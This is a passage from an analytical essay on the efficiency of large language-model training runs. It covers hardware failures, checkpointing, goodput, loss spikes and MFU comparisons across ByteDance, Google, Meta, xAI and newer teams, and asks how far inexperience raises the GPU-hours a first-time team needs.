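The same symptom can come from hardware or from a team's own mistakes. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, its engineers' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses and infrastructure caused the other 21. ByteRobust can therefore also revert to an earlier version of the code. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, the two simplest responses, removing a machine straight away and retrying, resolved 33% and 23% of failures. Undoing a code change resolved another 9%.

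Some machines pass every check and still fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues call them "lemon nodes" and found 40 by looking for machines with long histories of failed jobs, repair tickets and error codes. On the larger cluster, lemon nodes made up 1.2% of the machines but affected 13% of daily jobs. After Meta began removing them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. Users had been avoiding machines they distrusted, but their choices correlated poorly with failures, so a first-time team can't rely on its staff's hunches about which machines are bad.

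### Spare machines

Restart time also depends on how much of the job has to be set up again. *MoFa* (2025), which models the speed of large training jobs, distinguishes three levels of restart. A crashed program needs only its processes restarted, and a broken machine needs a replacement. If nobody knows the cause, the scheduler has to reallocate every machine in the job.

ByteDance keeps spare machines that have already passed their tests and loaded the software. It estimates how many machines could fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which came to only four for a job on 1,024 machines. In tests, this made restarts up to 11 times as fast as requeuing the whole job. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, also restarted a 16,384-GPU job after a code change, which needs no new machines, in 65 seconds instead of 768. Engineers hold less urgent changes until the next failure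 so that they don't have to stop the job separately to make them.

Google designed its TPU systems to have spares. The chips come in blocks of 64, and optical switches can connect any of the blocks to form a larger machine, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). A full system of Ironwood, Google's newest training chip, has 144 blocks. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 blocks, leaving 16 as spares.

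### Checkpoints that barely interrupt training

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training and write the training state to disk. An asynchronous checkpoint first copies the state to the CPU's memory, and training continues while the machine writes that copy to disk or sends it elsewhere.

Wan and colleagues saved after every step. They compared methods by training a 256-billion-parameter sparse model on 16,384 of NVIDIA's less powerful L20 GPUs. Megatron-LM's ordinary save stopped training for 13 seconds each time, which cut MFU to 43% of its normal value. ByteRobust's save stopped training for 0.02 seconds and kept MFU at 99% of normal. Each machine also stores a copy of its data on another machine, outside any group that ByteRobust might remove together.

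With a checkpoint at every step, a failure destroys almost no work, and nearly all the lost time comes from the restart. Faster saving matters more as jobs grow. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that Meta's runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs spent about 90% of their time on useful training, assuming five minutes per save, five minutes per restart and the best interval between saves. With the same save and restart times, the formula above gives only about 70% for 12,000 GPUs on that cluster. To reach 90% at that size, Meta would have to save in about 10 seconds or reduce its failure rate by a factor of six.

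### The goodput of ByteDance and Google

With ByteRobust, the cumulative share of productive time peaked at 97% in a three-month job that pretrained a dense model of more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs. It slipped later, when engineers introduced training on long texts and their new code failed several times. The share was somewhat lower in a one-month job on the same cluster, which trained a sparse model of over 200 billion parameters.

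ByteDance lists 175 incidents for the dense job and 125 for the sparse one, including deliberate code updates. If the lists are complete, the dense job stopped about every 12 hours and the sparse job about every 6, on the same number of GPUs. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra stops to the custom software that sparse models need. With 97% of its time productive, the dense job lost about 22 minutes per stop. That is slightly more than the upper limit for Llama 3, so the dense job's total was better because it stopped less often.

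*Gemini* (2023), the report on the first models of that name, defines goodput as the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps. Google had previously restored jobs from checkpoints in storage. For Gemini, it kept duplicate copies of the training state in the chips' memory and recovered directly from an intact copy. This raised goodput for its largest job from 85% to 97%, even though the job was much larger than before.

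By 2025, Google was training Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. At three failures an hour, waiting ten minutes for a replacement each time would have wasted half the run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system instead drops the affected group of chips within tens of seconds and continues at about 97% of full speed until the group returns.

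The Gemini 2.5 run spent 93.4% of its time computing. Jouppi and colleagues compare that figure with the earlier 97% and call the two measures similar, but the 2023 definition would exclude replays and rollbacks, which made up about 4.5% of the run's steps. Without them, goodput was about 89%, close to the 90% that Microsoft AI reports for MAI-Base-1.

Meta has tried a similar approach. Its *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports an effective training time of 44% when every failure stopped all the GPUs for 10 minutes. Letting the other copies of the model continue while one restarts cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the figure to 80%. These numbers fit the simple formula quite well. If 10-minute stalls took up 56% of the time, failures came about every 18 minutes, and at that rate 3-minute stalls would leave 83% of the time for training.

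*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) splits a training run into separate learners that don't have to stay synchronized. In its simulations, some part of the cluster was always training when there were enough learners.

### Wrong results without an error

A defective chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The chips combine their results at every step, so one bad number can spread to every copy of the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, notes that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests missed.

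These events are rare, but a long run will probably have some. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to them, and Google expected one every week or two when training the first Gemini. They seem to matter less on smaller jobs, since Kokolis and colleagues say users of Meta's research clusters rarely complained about them.

In its earlier large runs, Google could take many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to repeat a large number of possibly corrupted steps. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip, which identified bad chips within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or roughly one in every 6,700 steps of the run. This test works only if healthy chips always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a step, and Microsoft AI gave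 up some speed to ensure that they do.

Teams that buy their chips have less to work with when looking for faulty hardware. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faulty GPUs. As a last resort, ByteRobust runs a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines, then regroups them and runs it again. If one machine is faulty, one group fails in each run, and the groups are arranged so that only that machine is in both failed groups. When a job began producing invalid numbers, finding the cause and restarting took 71 minutes on average, compared with about a minute and a half for an ordinary GPU error.

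### The cluster behind Solar Open

Upstage trained Solar Open on a cluster of 63 machines with 504 B200 GPUs, using 60 machines at a time and keeping three spare. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses 55 days of monitoring data and 73 days of logs from that cluster. Lablup supplied the cluster's management software. The study describes failures in unusual detail for a company like Upstage, which has much less experience than Meta or Google.

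Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56 hours. Each failure lost about an hour of work on average. For most of the period the job saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, while the Young–Daly formula recommends every 45 minutes. The longer interval wasted little time, since saving checkpoints and repeating steps took 2.2% of the time and would have taken 1.3% at the best interval.

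Recovery took much longer. Loading the model and data alone took a median of 31 minutes, at about a fifth of the storage system's maximum read speed. Median total downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand and 1.9 hours when the software restarted it. One manual recovery took 53 hours, and the long delays tended to come at night and on weekends.

With a failure every 56 hours, a team can tolerate a three-hour recovery. At the same failure rate per chip, a 6,000-GPU job would run for only about four and a half hours between failures, and three-hour recoveries would keep it down about 40% of the time.

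Automatic restarts helped less than the study's headline figures suggest. The study reports a success rate of 33% for automatic retries and 12.5% for manual restarts, but the 33% counts chains of attempts, and 4 of the 12 chains got the job training again. Those chains contained 61 retries, so only about 7% of individual retries succeeded. One chain failed 30 times in a row because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. The software's main advantage was that it kept retrying, about every 11 minutes, when nobody was at work.

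The cluster also had fewer usable spares than it appeared to. Three machines accounted for over half of all exclusions from the main job, often because operators had noticed they were slow and given them other work. The cluster didn't record the speed of each training step, so staff could spot a slow machine only by comparing whole sessions. At one point, replacement hardware couldn't join the job because nobody had renewed its software licences, and retries failed for hours.

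The study also looked for early warnings in 751 measurements per machine. It could examine only the 10 failures in which an error code identified the machine and the time, and no measurement gave a consistent signal across them.

Multiplying the time between stops by the number of chips allows a rough comparison between runs of different sizes.

| Run | Chips | Time between stops | GPU-hours per stop | Source |
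|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense | 9,600 Hopper | about 12 hours | 120,000 | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteDance, sparse | 9,600 Hopper | about 6 hours | 55,000 | Wan and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 5.1 hours | 31,000 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Solar Open | 480 B200 | 56 hours | 27,000 | *From Detection to Recovery* |

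Each organisation counts stops differently, so small differences in the table mean little, but the two newcomers' jobs stopped about twice as often per chip as Llama 3's. Both newcomers used Blackwell-generation chips, while the others used the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The newer hardware may therefore explain the difference just as well as inexperience does.

### Loss spikes

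Training can also lose time when every chip works correctly. The loss (the model's prediction error) sometimes jumps, as it did with OPT, and if it stays high, engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The discarded work doesn't lower MFU, because the chips ran at full speed throughout.

*COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, explains one cause of loss spikes. The optimizer scales its adjustments using a running average of recent gradients. When engineers enlarge the batch and raise the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) to match, that average lags behind, and the adjustments are too large for a few steps. These spikes usually pass on their own. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes rolling back for wide spikes and ignoring narrow ones. Most of the model's spikes came in the first 40% of training.

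Google had about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM. Each time, its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of text that seemed to have set off the spike. Newer experiments suggest a cause other than the text. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping such batches only delayed the next spike, and that an otherwise identical run with a different random seed had no spike at the same point. The paper concludes that the model's parameters and the optimizer's state had already become unstable.

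*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows how much time a team can lose this way. While training a 375-billion-parameter model, its developers hit a spike near step 200,520 and restarted from the step 200,500 checkpoint more than 40 times without getting past it. Going back to step 200,000 solved the problem. Another spike shortly before had required going back about 3,500 steps.

Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help if the latest one already contains the instability. The team then needs older checkpoints and has to judge how far back to go. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, 184 of 267 spikes occurred on stretches of training that the developers later discarded, although repeated attempts at the same stretch probably inflate that number. In the second phase, 38 of 109 spikes occurred on discarded stretches.

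Some large runs avoid loss spikes almost entirely. Meta saw few while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct the model's training. It started with small batches for stability and increased the batch size in stages.

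## How much of the gap comes from inexperience?

Beam's run delivered about 14% of its chips' peak throughput. Llama 3's delivered at least 37%, based on Meta's figures of 41% MFU and more than 90% effective training time. Meta therefore got about 2.6 times as much training as Reflection per unit of peak throughput. Meta had years of practice and Reflection had little, but inexperience doesn't explain the whole gap, because Reflection also trained a sparse model on very new chips, which would have lowered any team's utilization.

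### Same team, different figure

Some teams have published MFU for two set-ups. Each row below compares two set-ups used by the same team, or run on the same team's software, so a difference in skill can't explain the drop.

| What changed | Team and model | MFU before | MFU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak used as the denominator, from 16-bit to 8-bit | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | 39–44% | 19–22% |
| Dense model to sparse model, both in 8-bit on H100s | NVIDIA's software, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 19% |
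| Texts lengthened to 131,072 tokens | Meta, Llama 3 405B | 41% | 38% |
| Four times as many GPUs, same batch | ByteDance, 175B dense model | 65% | 59% |
| More and smaller experts, twice as many GPUs | Microsoft AI, MAI-Base-1 | 22% | 16% |

New chips also lower utilization, because their software is immature. On one H100 test, NVIDIA's own engineers needed most of 2024 to raise utilization from 34% to 54%.

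These effects overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined size, but they tend to affect newcomers at the same time. Reflection and Upstage both trained sparse models on Blackwell-generation chips, while much of the experienced teams' published record covers dense models on older hardware, so comparing the two groups is partly comparing training runs from 2024 with those from 2026.

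Two other biases make first-time teams look better than they are. Many new companies hire veterans, so the most important people on a company's first run have often done one before. Failed attempts go unreported, so the first-time teams on record are probably better than the average first-time team.

### xAI's 11%

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, looks like the best evidence that money can't buy utilization. In spring 2026, The Information reported in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* that the company had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks. The source was a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called the figure "appallingly low", although the same researcher said most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting past 40%.

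The memo seems to be the one described in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Michael Nicolls, an executive at SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, wrote it. He called the training performance of xAI's chips "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article doesn't give a number, so the only source for the 11% is one unnamed person.

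Neither article says whether the figure describes one training run or the whole fleet, but there are signs that it includes idle chips. The Information explains low utilization by "bursty" use, in which researchers run a large experiment and then leave the chips idle while they study the results. These idle periods would lower a fleet-wide average but not the MFU of a running job. An online digest of the article, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), adds that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to look busier, which would also make sense only if managers were watching a fleet-wide average.

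If the 11% figure includes idle time, it equals the share of time xAI's chips were working multiplied by their MFU while they worked. If that MFU was 20%, which Microsoft AI reached with MAI-Base-1, the chips would have been busy 55% of the time. If it was 40%, they would have been busy a little over a quarter of the time. So the 11% could come from ordinary training jobs on a fleet that was idle about half the time, very good jobs on a fleet that was idle most of the time, or bad jobs running around the clock.

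Utilization also depends on the kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. It writes them one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory and do little arithmetic with each parameter. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that heavy use of reinforcement learning would make such a low figure unsurprising. Serving a chatbot to users also involves generating text one token at a time, which lowers a fleet's average utilization.

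Most news reports compared xAI's 11% with unsuitable figures. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compared it with 43% for Meta's fleet and 46% for Google's. But 46% is PaLM's MFU from 2022, and 43% is close to Llama 3's, so both figures probably describe single training runs. A better comparison is NVIDIA's average of 17.2% for language-model training across its fleet measurements, although that average leaves out chips with no job to run. xAI was behind that average by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 3.6 if the benchmark is 40%.

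Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, has also offered a hardware explanation, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Colossus 1, xAI's first large cluster, mixed roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a job that spans all three, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

That can't explain much of the shortfall. An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so its peak is the same 989 trillion FLOP/s, while a GB200's is about 2,500 trillion. If every GB200 slowed down to the H100s' pace, the cluster would still have 88% of its combined peak:

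(220,000 × 989) / (200,000 × 989 + 20,000 × 2,500) ≈ 0.88

A job that would otherwise run at 40% utilization would fall to 35%, still far above 11%. xAI could also have avoided this drop by giving each type of chip its own jobs, and Colossus 1 held less than half of the company's GPUs.

Wccftech blames immature software and says xAI is targeting 50%, but gives no date. If that figure refers to the MFU of a training run, the target is very ambitious. NVIDIA's own benchmarks reach slightly over 50% for dense models on H100s, and no large sparse run on record comes close to that.

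xAI is also a strange example of inexperience. It had trained several generations of its Grok models by then, so it doesn't count as a first-time team, and its founders included engineers from Google and Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) noted in February. By mid-March, nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left, and Fortune reported that about a dozen senior engineers had gone before the latest departures. The memo followed within weeks. If skill was the problem, xAI may have lost experience rather than never having had it. The company was already hiring replacements from Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and it put a SpaceX software director in charge of its computing infrastructure.

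A company with more chips than it can use also has little reason to keep them all busy. xAI gained a reason when its rivals started paying for the spare capacity. Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, and by November rented computing power brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). By then Musk was warning engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. A newcomer that rents its chips by the hour has a financial reason to keep them busy from the first day.

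The 11% figure shows that a rich company with plenty of chips can still use its fleet badly, even after training several models. It doesn't measure how efficiently xAI's main training runs used their chips, and it can't be used to calculate how much more a newcomer would pay.

### Small runs by little-known teams

Some little-known teams have reached an MFU that would be good even for a large laboratory. Arkios is an English-Nepali model with 1.04 billion parameters from a small company, Karela Technologies. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Arkios*, report an MFU of 42.95% on a single machine with eight H100s, using training software they wrote themselves.

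Their first version reached 3.1% hardware utilization. They measured where the time went and found two defects in how their code called NVIDIA's fast attention routine. With some array sizes, for example, the software fell back to a much slower routine without crashing or showing an error. Fixing both defects made training about 14 times as fast. The run took 79 hours and cost about $2,500, but without the fixes it would have taken a month and a half and cost around $35,000.

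The published numbers are consistent after one correction. The paper reports a speed of 68,052 tokens per second for the whole machine, but that must be the speed of each GPU. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that speed is 43% of one H100's peak, and eight GPUs would process the 150 billion training tokens in 77 hours. The run took 79 hours, including recovery from a memory fault in one GPU, so goodput was about 97%.

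Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, trained a family of Romanian models at a nuclear physics institute near Bucharest, using four H100s and a modified version of a public training program called nanoChat. The author, the chips and the training text stayed the same throughout, yet MFU varied more than fourfold with the size of the model:

| Parameters | MFU | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 12.4% | 664,000 |
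| 560 million | 48.1% | 589,000 |
| 1.5 billion | 51.0% | 224,000 |
| 3.2 billion | 51.9% | 105,000 |
| 6 billion | 41.8% | 45,000 |

The smallest model does so little arithmetic in each step that launching kernels and moving data take most of the time. Rotaru suspects that memory and communication slowed the largest model, but didn't measure where its time went. Someone who saw only the 12.4% figure might have concluded that the author was a beginner.

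NVIDIA's software reached 54.5% on 64 H100s with a 70-billion-parameter dense model. Rotaru's best result is within 5% of that in relative terms, and the Arkios team would need about 1.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same computation. (Small teams also prefer to publish good numbers, and two of them are hardly a survey.)

Training on one machine avoids most of the problems of large runs. The GPUs exchange data over fast internal links, so a slow network can't slow them down, and a model of a few billion parameters doesn't need an eight-stage pipeline. Upstage at first lost 22% of its throughput per GPU when it moved to 60 machines.

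Failures add to the difference. In the earlier example of a prepared and an unprepared team, poor preparation would multiply the bill by about 1.1 on 1,000 chips and 1.5 on 6,000.

The skill gap therefore does seem to appear mainly at large scale. Arkios's 3.1% is a partial exception, since a beginner's mistake can waste most of a single chip's capacity. But its developers found the mistake on one rented GPU, at roughly $4 an hour. At that price, an hour on a cluster the size of Beam's would cost about $24,000, and some faults appear only at that size.

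### Different submitters on the same chips

The fairest test would have several teams train the same model on the same number of identical chips. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, comes close to this. It measures how long each system takes to train a model to a set quality. These times vary randomly by very roughly 5% either way, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, so small differences between submitters mean little.

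One problem with MLPerf Training results is that the organisations submitting them can have a commercial interest in fast times. In the June 2026 round, version 6.0, the cloud company Lambda lists eight submitters for NVIDIA's GB300 racks: Lambda itself, Nebius, CoreWeave, Oracle, Dell, GigaComputing, HPE and NVIDIA. All eight make, sell or rent this hardware. Nebius, another cloud company, highlights in green the times that were fastest among submitters with the same type of GPU and a similar number of them. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), where submitters describe their own entries, the chipmaker AMD presents its results as progress for its Instinct GPUs.

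A few MLPerf entrants are new, including the University of Florida, which was a first-time submitter in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). But a team's first benchmark entry may not be its first large training run, and because the suite is open-source, a new entrant can learn from code that others have tuned.

The tests are also very short, with record times of about ten minutes or less for the large language models, so the results include almost none of the failures and slow restarts that were such a problem for Reflection. The spread between these submitters could give a lower bound on the effect of skill, but we could infer little from it about a team that had nobody to tune its software or had to keep a job running for weeks.

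MLPerf is more useful for showing how much utilization and speed vary when skilled engineers do all the work. In the November 2026 round, version 6.1, NVIDIA (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3 in 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s and in 4.14 minutes on the same number of its new Vera Rubin chips. The gap was smaller in the previous generation. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that GB300 systems were up to 60% faster than GB200 systems. Anyone who compares two teams by training time or GPU-hours could easily mistake a hardware difference like this for a difference in skill.

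Cluster size matters about as much. In the June round, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300s in 2.02 minutes:

- On 1,024 GPUs, 8.03 minutes is about 8,200 GPU-minutes.
- On 8,192 GPUs, 2.02 minutes is about 16,500 GPU-minutes.

The larger cluster used twice as much chip time to train the same model to the same quality. Some of the extra time probably comes from batch size rather than idle chips, since very large batches usually need more training text to reach a given quality. Dense models can scale better. Llama 3.1 405B took only 13% more chip time on 8,192 Blackwell GPUs in June 2026 than on the 5,120 NVIDIA used in November 2025, although newer software may have helped.

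The results also show that progress slows once engineers have tuned a test thoroughly. NVIDIA's best time for one small fine-tuning task on 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs was 0.40 minutes in November 2025 and still 0.4 minutes the following June. On the newer Vera Rubin chips, updated software had already beaten some of NVIDIA's official times by the day NVIDIA announced them. A newcomer using the latest chips is therefore working with software that the chipmaker is still tuning.

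### A range for the part due to inexperience

Real training runs are a better basis for an estimate if they are similar enough. The closest match for Beam is MAI-Base-1, another sparse model trained on Blackwell-generation chips. When nothing interfered, it ran at nearly the same speed as Beam, about 470 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with attention excluded from both counts.

Interruptions and slow recoveries therefore account for the whole difference between the two runs. Over the full run, MAI-Base-1 kept 90% of its undisturbed speed, or about 425 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Beam kept about two-thirds, or 315 trillion, so Reflection needed about 1.35 times as many GPU-hours for the same computation. In the final stretch, after the relaunch, it needed about 1.2 times as many.

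That leaves a factor of almost 2 in the original 2.6-fold gap between Beam and Llama 3. This remaining factor comes from the type of model, the chips and how each company counts, and an experienced team training Beam would have had it too.

Even the 1.35 may overstate the effect of inexperience. Beam's GB300s were newer than Microsoft AI's GB200s, and Reflection could hardly have prevented the power failures that shut down its whole fleet. But Microsoft AI isn't necessarily the best in the field. If OpenAI or Anthropic can train a similar model at 25% MFU, Reflection's disadvantage is larger than this comparison suggests.

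Comparing Apertus with Llama 3 gives a higher figure. The comparison is reasonable because Apertus is also a dense model, and the Swiss team trained it on chips of the H100's generation. The team planned for a delivered utilization of 21%, against at least 37% for Llama 3, a factor of about 1.8. Newer software and a quarter as many chips gave the team an advantage over Meta, but it also had a power cap and had to share its supercomputer. The team's second large model, trained on the same machine, delivered only about 17%, which suggests that the machine and its schedule lowered utilization more than inexperience did.

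For a capable first-time team, inexperience probably raises the GPU-hours needed for a given model by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, with a best guess of about 1.4. Most of the increase comes from lower goodput. A badly prepared team could do much worse. If its software stayed as inefficient as Upstage's first version, it would need 1.8 times as many GPU-hours. If it also recovered from failures like the unprepared team in the example, that would multiply the GPU-hours by another 1.5, for a total factor of about 2.7.

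The range is fairly uncertain because it rests on two pairs of runs that differ in more than experience. Better data could easily move either end by a few tenths. Because failed runs go unreported, an average newcomer probably belongs in the upper half of the range or above it. A much safer conclusion is that inexperience doesn't explain most of the difference between Llama 3's 41% MFU and the roughly 20% that recent newcomers reached, since Microsoft AI also ended up at 20%.

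## Can a newcomer copy, rent or hire the experience?

Inexperience probably raises the GPU-hours a capable newcomer needs by a factor of about 1.4, mostly through lost goodput. Fast training code is the easiest part of the missing experience to acquire, because much of it is free to download. Knowledge of how to keep a job running on a particular cluster is harder to get from outside.

### Public software

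Reflection built Beam's software from Megatron-LM, which is public and which NVIDIA keeps improving. In March 2026, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reported 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. NVIDIA has since announced a record of 1,648 trillion for the same model and chip, about a third of the chip's 8-bit peak.

The main alternative is TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training framework. *TorchTitan* (2024) reported that an early version reached an MFU of 33 to 42% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model on 8 or 128 H100s. *TorchTPU* (2026), which describes software for running PyTorch on Google's TPUs, reports much larger tests. The dense Llama 3 405B reached at least 50% MFU on 1,024 Ironwood TPUs, and the sparse Qwen3-235B reached 28% on 8,192. ByteDance reported 55% for a dense model and 28% for a sparse one with its own software,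 so a newcomer using Ironwood TPUs can download software that achieves similar utilization.

Other combinations of framework, chip and model do much worse. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* describes training DeepSeek-V3 with TorchTitan on 256 B200s, jointly with the cloud company Nebius. The job first processed 651 tokens per second (per GPU, judging by the size of the number). Adding DeepEP, DeepSeek's public library for sending tokens to their experts, raised that to 859, and 8-bit arithmetic in the experts raised it to 918. The table compares these speeds with Megatron Core's for the same model.

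| Software | Chips | Number format | Tokens per second per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | 256 B200 | 16-bit | 651 | PyTorch |
| TorchTitan with DeepEP | 256 B200 | 16-bit | 859 | PyTorch |
| TorchTitan with DeepEP | 256 B200 | partly 8-bit | 918 | PyTorch |
| Megatron Core | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 1,412 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Megatron Core | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 3,298 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
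| Megatron Core | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 4,020 | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |

Megatron Core was faster on H100s than TorchTitan was on B200s, even though a B200's peak speed is more than twice an H100's. NVIDIA's even distribution of tokens among experts inflates its figures, and the GB200's rack-wide links explain part of its lead. Even so, the choice between two free programs can matter more than all the differences attributed to inexperience in the previous comparisons. A first-time team could pay several times more than necessary even if nothing in its run failed.

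NVIDIA also reports large gains for the slower frameworks. It says software changes made TorchTitan about six times as fast for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. JAX, Google's counterpart to PyTorch, became nearly ten times as fast in six months and reached 1,025 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. JAX must therefore have started at a little over 100 trillion FLOP/s, or 4 to 5% of the 16-bit peak.

These claims come from a supplier, but a customer's account is consistent with them. Nous Research, which develops open models, writes in *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* that TorchTitan's code for spreading experts over GPUs was initially "highly unoptimized". Nous's engineers added DeepEP themselves. They had also received B200s before PyTorch and Triton (a language for writing GPU kernels) fully supported the chip, and had the same frustrations as Upstage.

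Megatron-LM is faster than TorchTitan but harder to learn. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes it as hard for beginners and lists about 93,000 lines of core code for it, compared with 7,000 for TorchTitan. According to NVIDIA's Megatron Core report, many optimizations are available, but it is hard to know which to apply, when, and how they interact. Microsoft Research started from Megatron-LM and still spent 12 weeks tuning SIGMA.

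A newcomer can get some of this experience from NVIDIA. Its Megatron-LM software can simulate a large job on a single GPU, so a team can try out ways of dividing its model before it rents a cluster. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists training speeds for various models and chips, along with the settings that produced them. A team training one of those models on the same chips can copy the settings, but a team with a new model design has to repeat at least some of the tuning.

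### Guides and courses

Public advice on training is plentiful and mostly free. Hugging Face's Ultra-Scale Playbook took more than six months and draws on over 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The largest experiments used 512 GPUs, about half the size of a large run, so the guide covers speed better than the failures that come with scale.

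Argonne National Laboratory, the US research centre that houses Aurora, teaches supercomputer users who are new to language models. For an August 2026 course, *Pretraining LLMs* (Foreman, 2026) allots about 30 minutes to starting a run and 60 to keeping it going, including checkpoints and automatic restarts. That split seems about right, since newcomers lose most of their time after a run has started.

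*The Smol Training Playbook* is unusually useful because it describes what went wrong. Hugging Face's team had already trained several models when it began SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter dense model, on 384 H100s at an MFU of about 30%. It had tested its design thoroughly on shorter runs, and still hit four problems:

- Throughput collapsed within hours. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled a shared storage system, which began moving files to slower storage in the middle of training. The engineers copied the data to each machine's own drives. A replacement machine then needed an hour and a half to load it, so they kept a spare with the data already in place.
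- Sharp drops in speed continued. They also appeared on a single machine, which ruled out a bad GPU or cable. The new data loader built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, so short tests had barely shown the fault.
- The loss became noisy after the engineers switched to an older loader. They recognised the pattern from a shuffling bug they had found years before, and reshuffled the data.
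- After two days and about a trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse than the team's previous, smaller model had at the same point. GPUs that shared a matrix had all started from the same random numbers, so parts of the model began as near copies of one another. The team corrected this within a day and restarted from the beginning.

The last fault wasted the most GPU time. At the run's normal speed of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second per GPU, a trillion tokens takes about 2.2 days, or 20,000 GPU-hours. That is 9% of the successful run, which took 24 days according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. The logs, loss and throughput had looked normal, so a team that watched only MFU and goodput would have finished the run with a worse model.

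Anyone who reads the playbook can now check for these faults before launching. But the team diagnosed the last three using an older data loader that worked, the memory of an old bug, and saved checkpoints of an earlier model, all from previous projects. A first-time team has none of these. Hugging Face suggests asking the developers of open models for their intermediate checkpoints, which would replace the missing ones. Open reports such as K2-Horizon's, which records loss spikes and rollbacks, replace a little of the missing memory of past problems.

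### Renting help from suppliers

Suppliers' engineers help most when the fault is in their own product. When the Swiss team trained Apertus, NVIDIA and HPE worked on driver and network problems that the team could hardly have fixed alone. Few customers have the standing of a national supercomputing centre, and others may not get the same help.

Yi Tay, a researcher who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, had a much worse experience. Reka leased several clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips. In his 2024 account, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay calls the quality of these clusters a lottery. Some had only annoying problems that engineers could fix in a few hours. Others failed every few hours and were unusable. Even clusters from the same provider differed widely.

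Reka's MFU also varied from cluster to cluster. On systems with poor storage, it fell sharply whenever a colleague moved large amounts of data. Some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Support ranged from polite to canned replies to blaming the customer for everything, and Tay found it almost impossible to tell in advance what a cluster would be like. Reka ended up writing its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installing its own file system. (GPUs were scarce at the time, and providers have had two more years to improve.)

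A newcomer today could partly protect itself by running one of NVIDIA's published recipes on a cluster before committing to that cluster. If the run was far slower than the published speed, the newcomer would know within hours that the network was probably bad or some machines were slow. The test would provide little information about how often the cluster fails over a month, which matters more for goodput.

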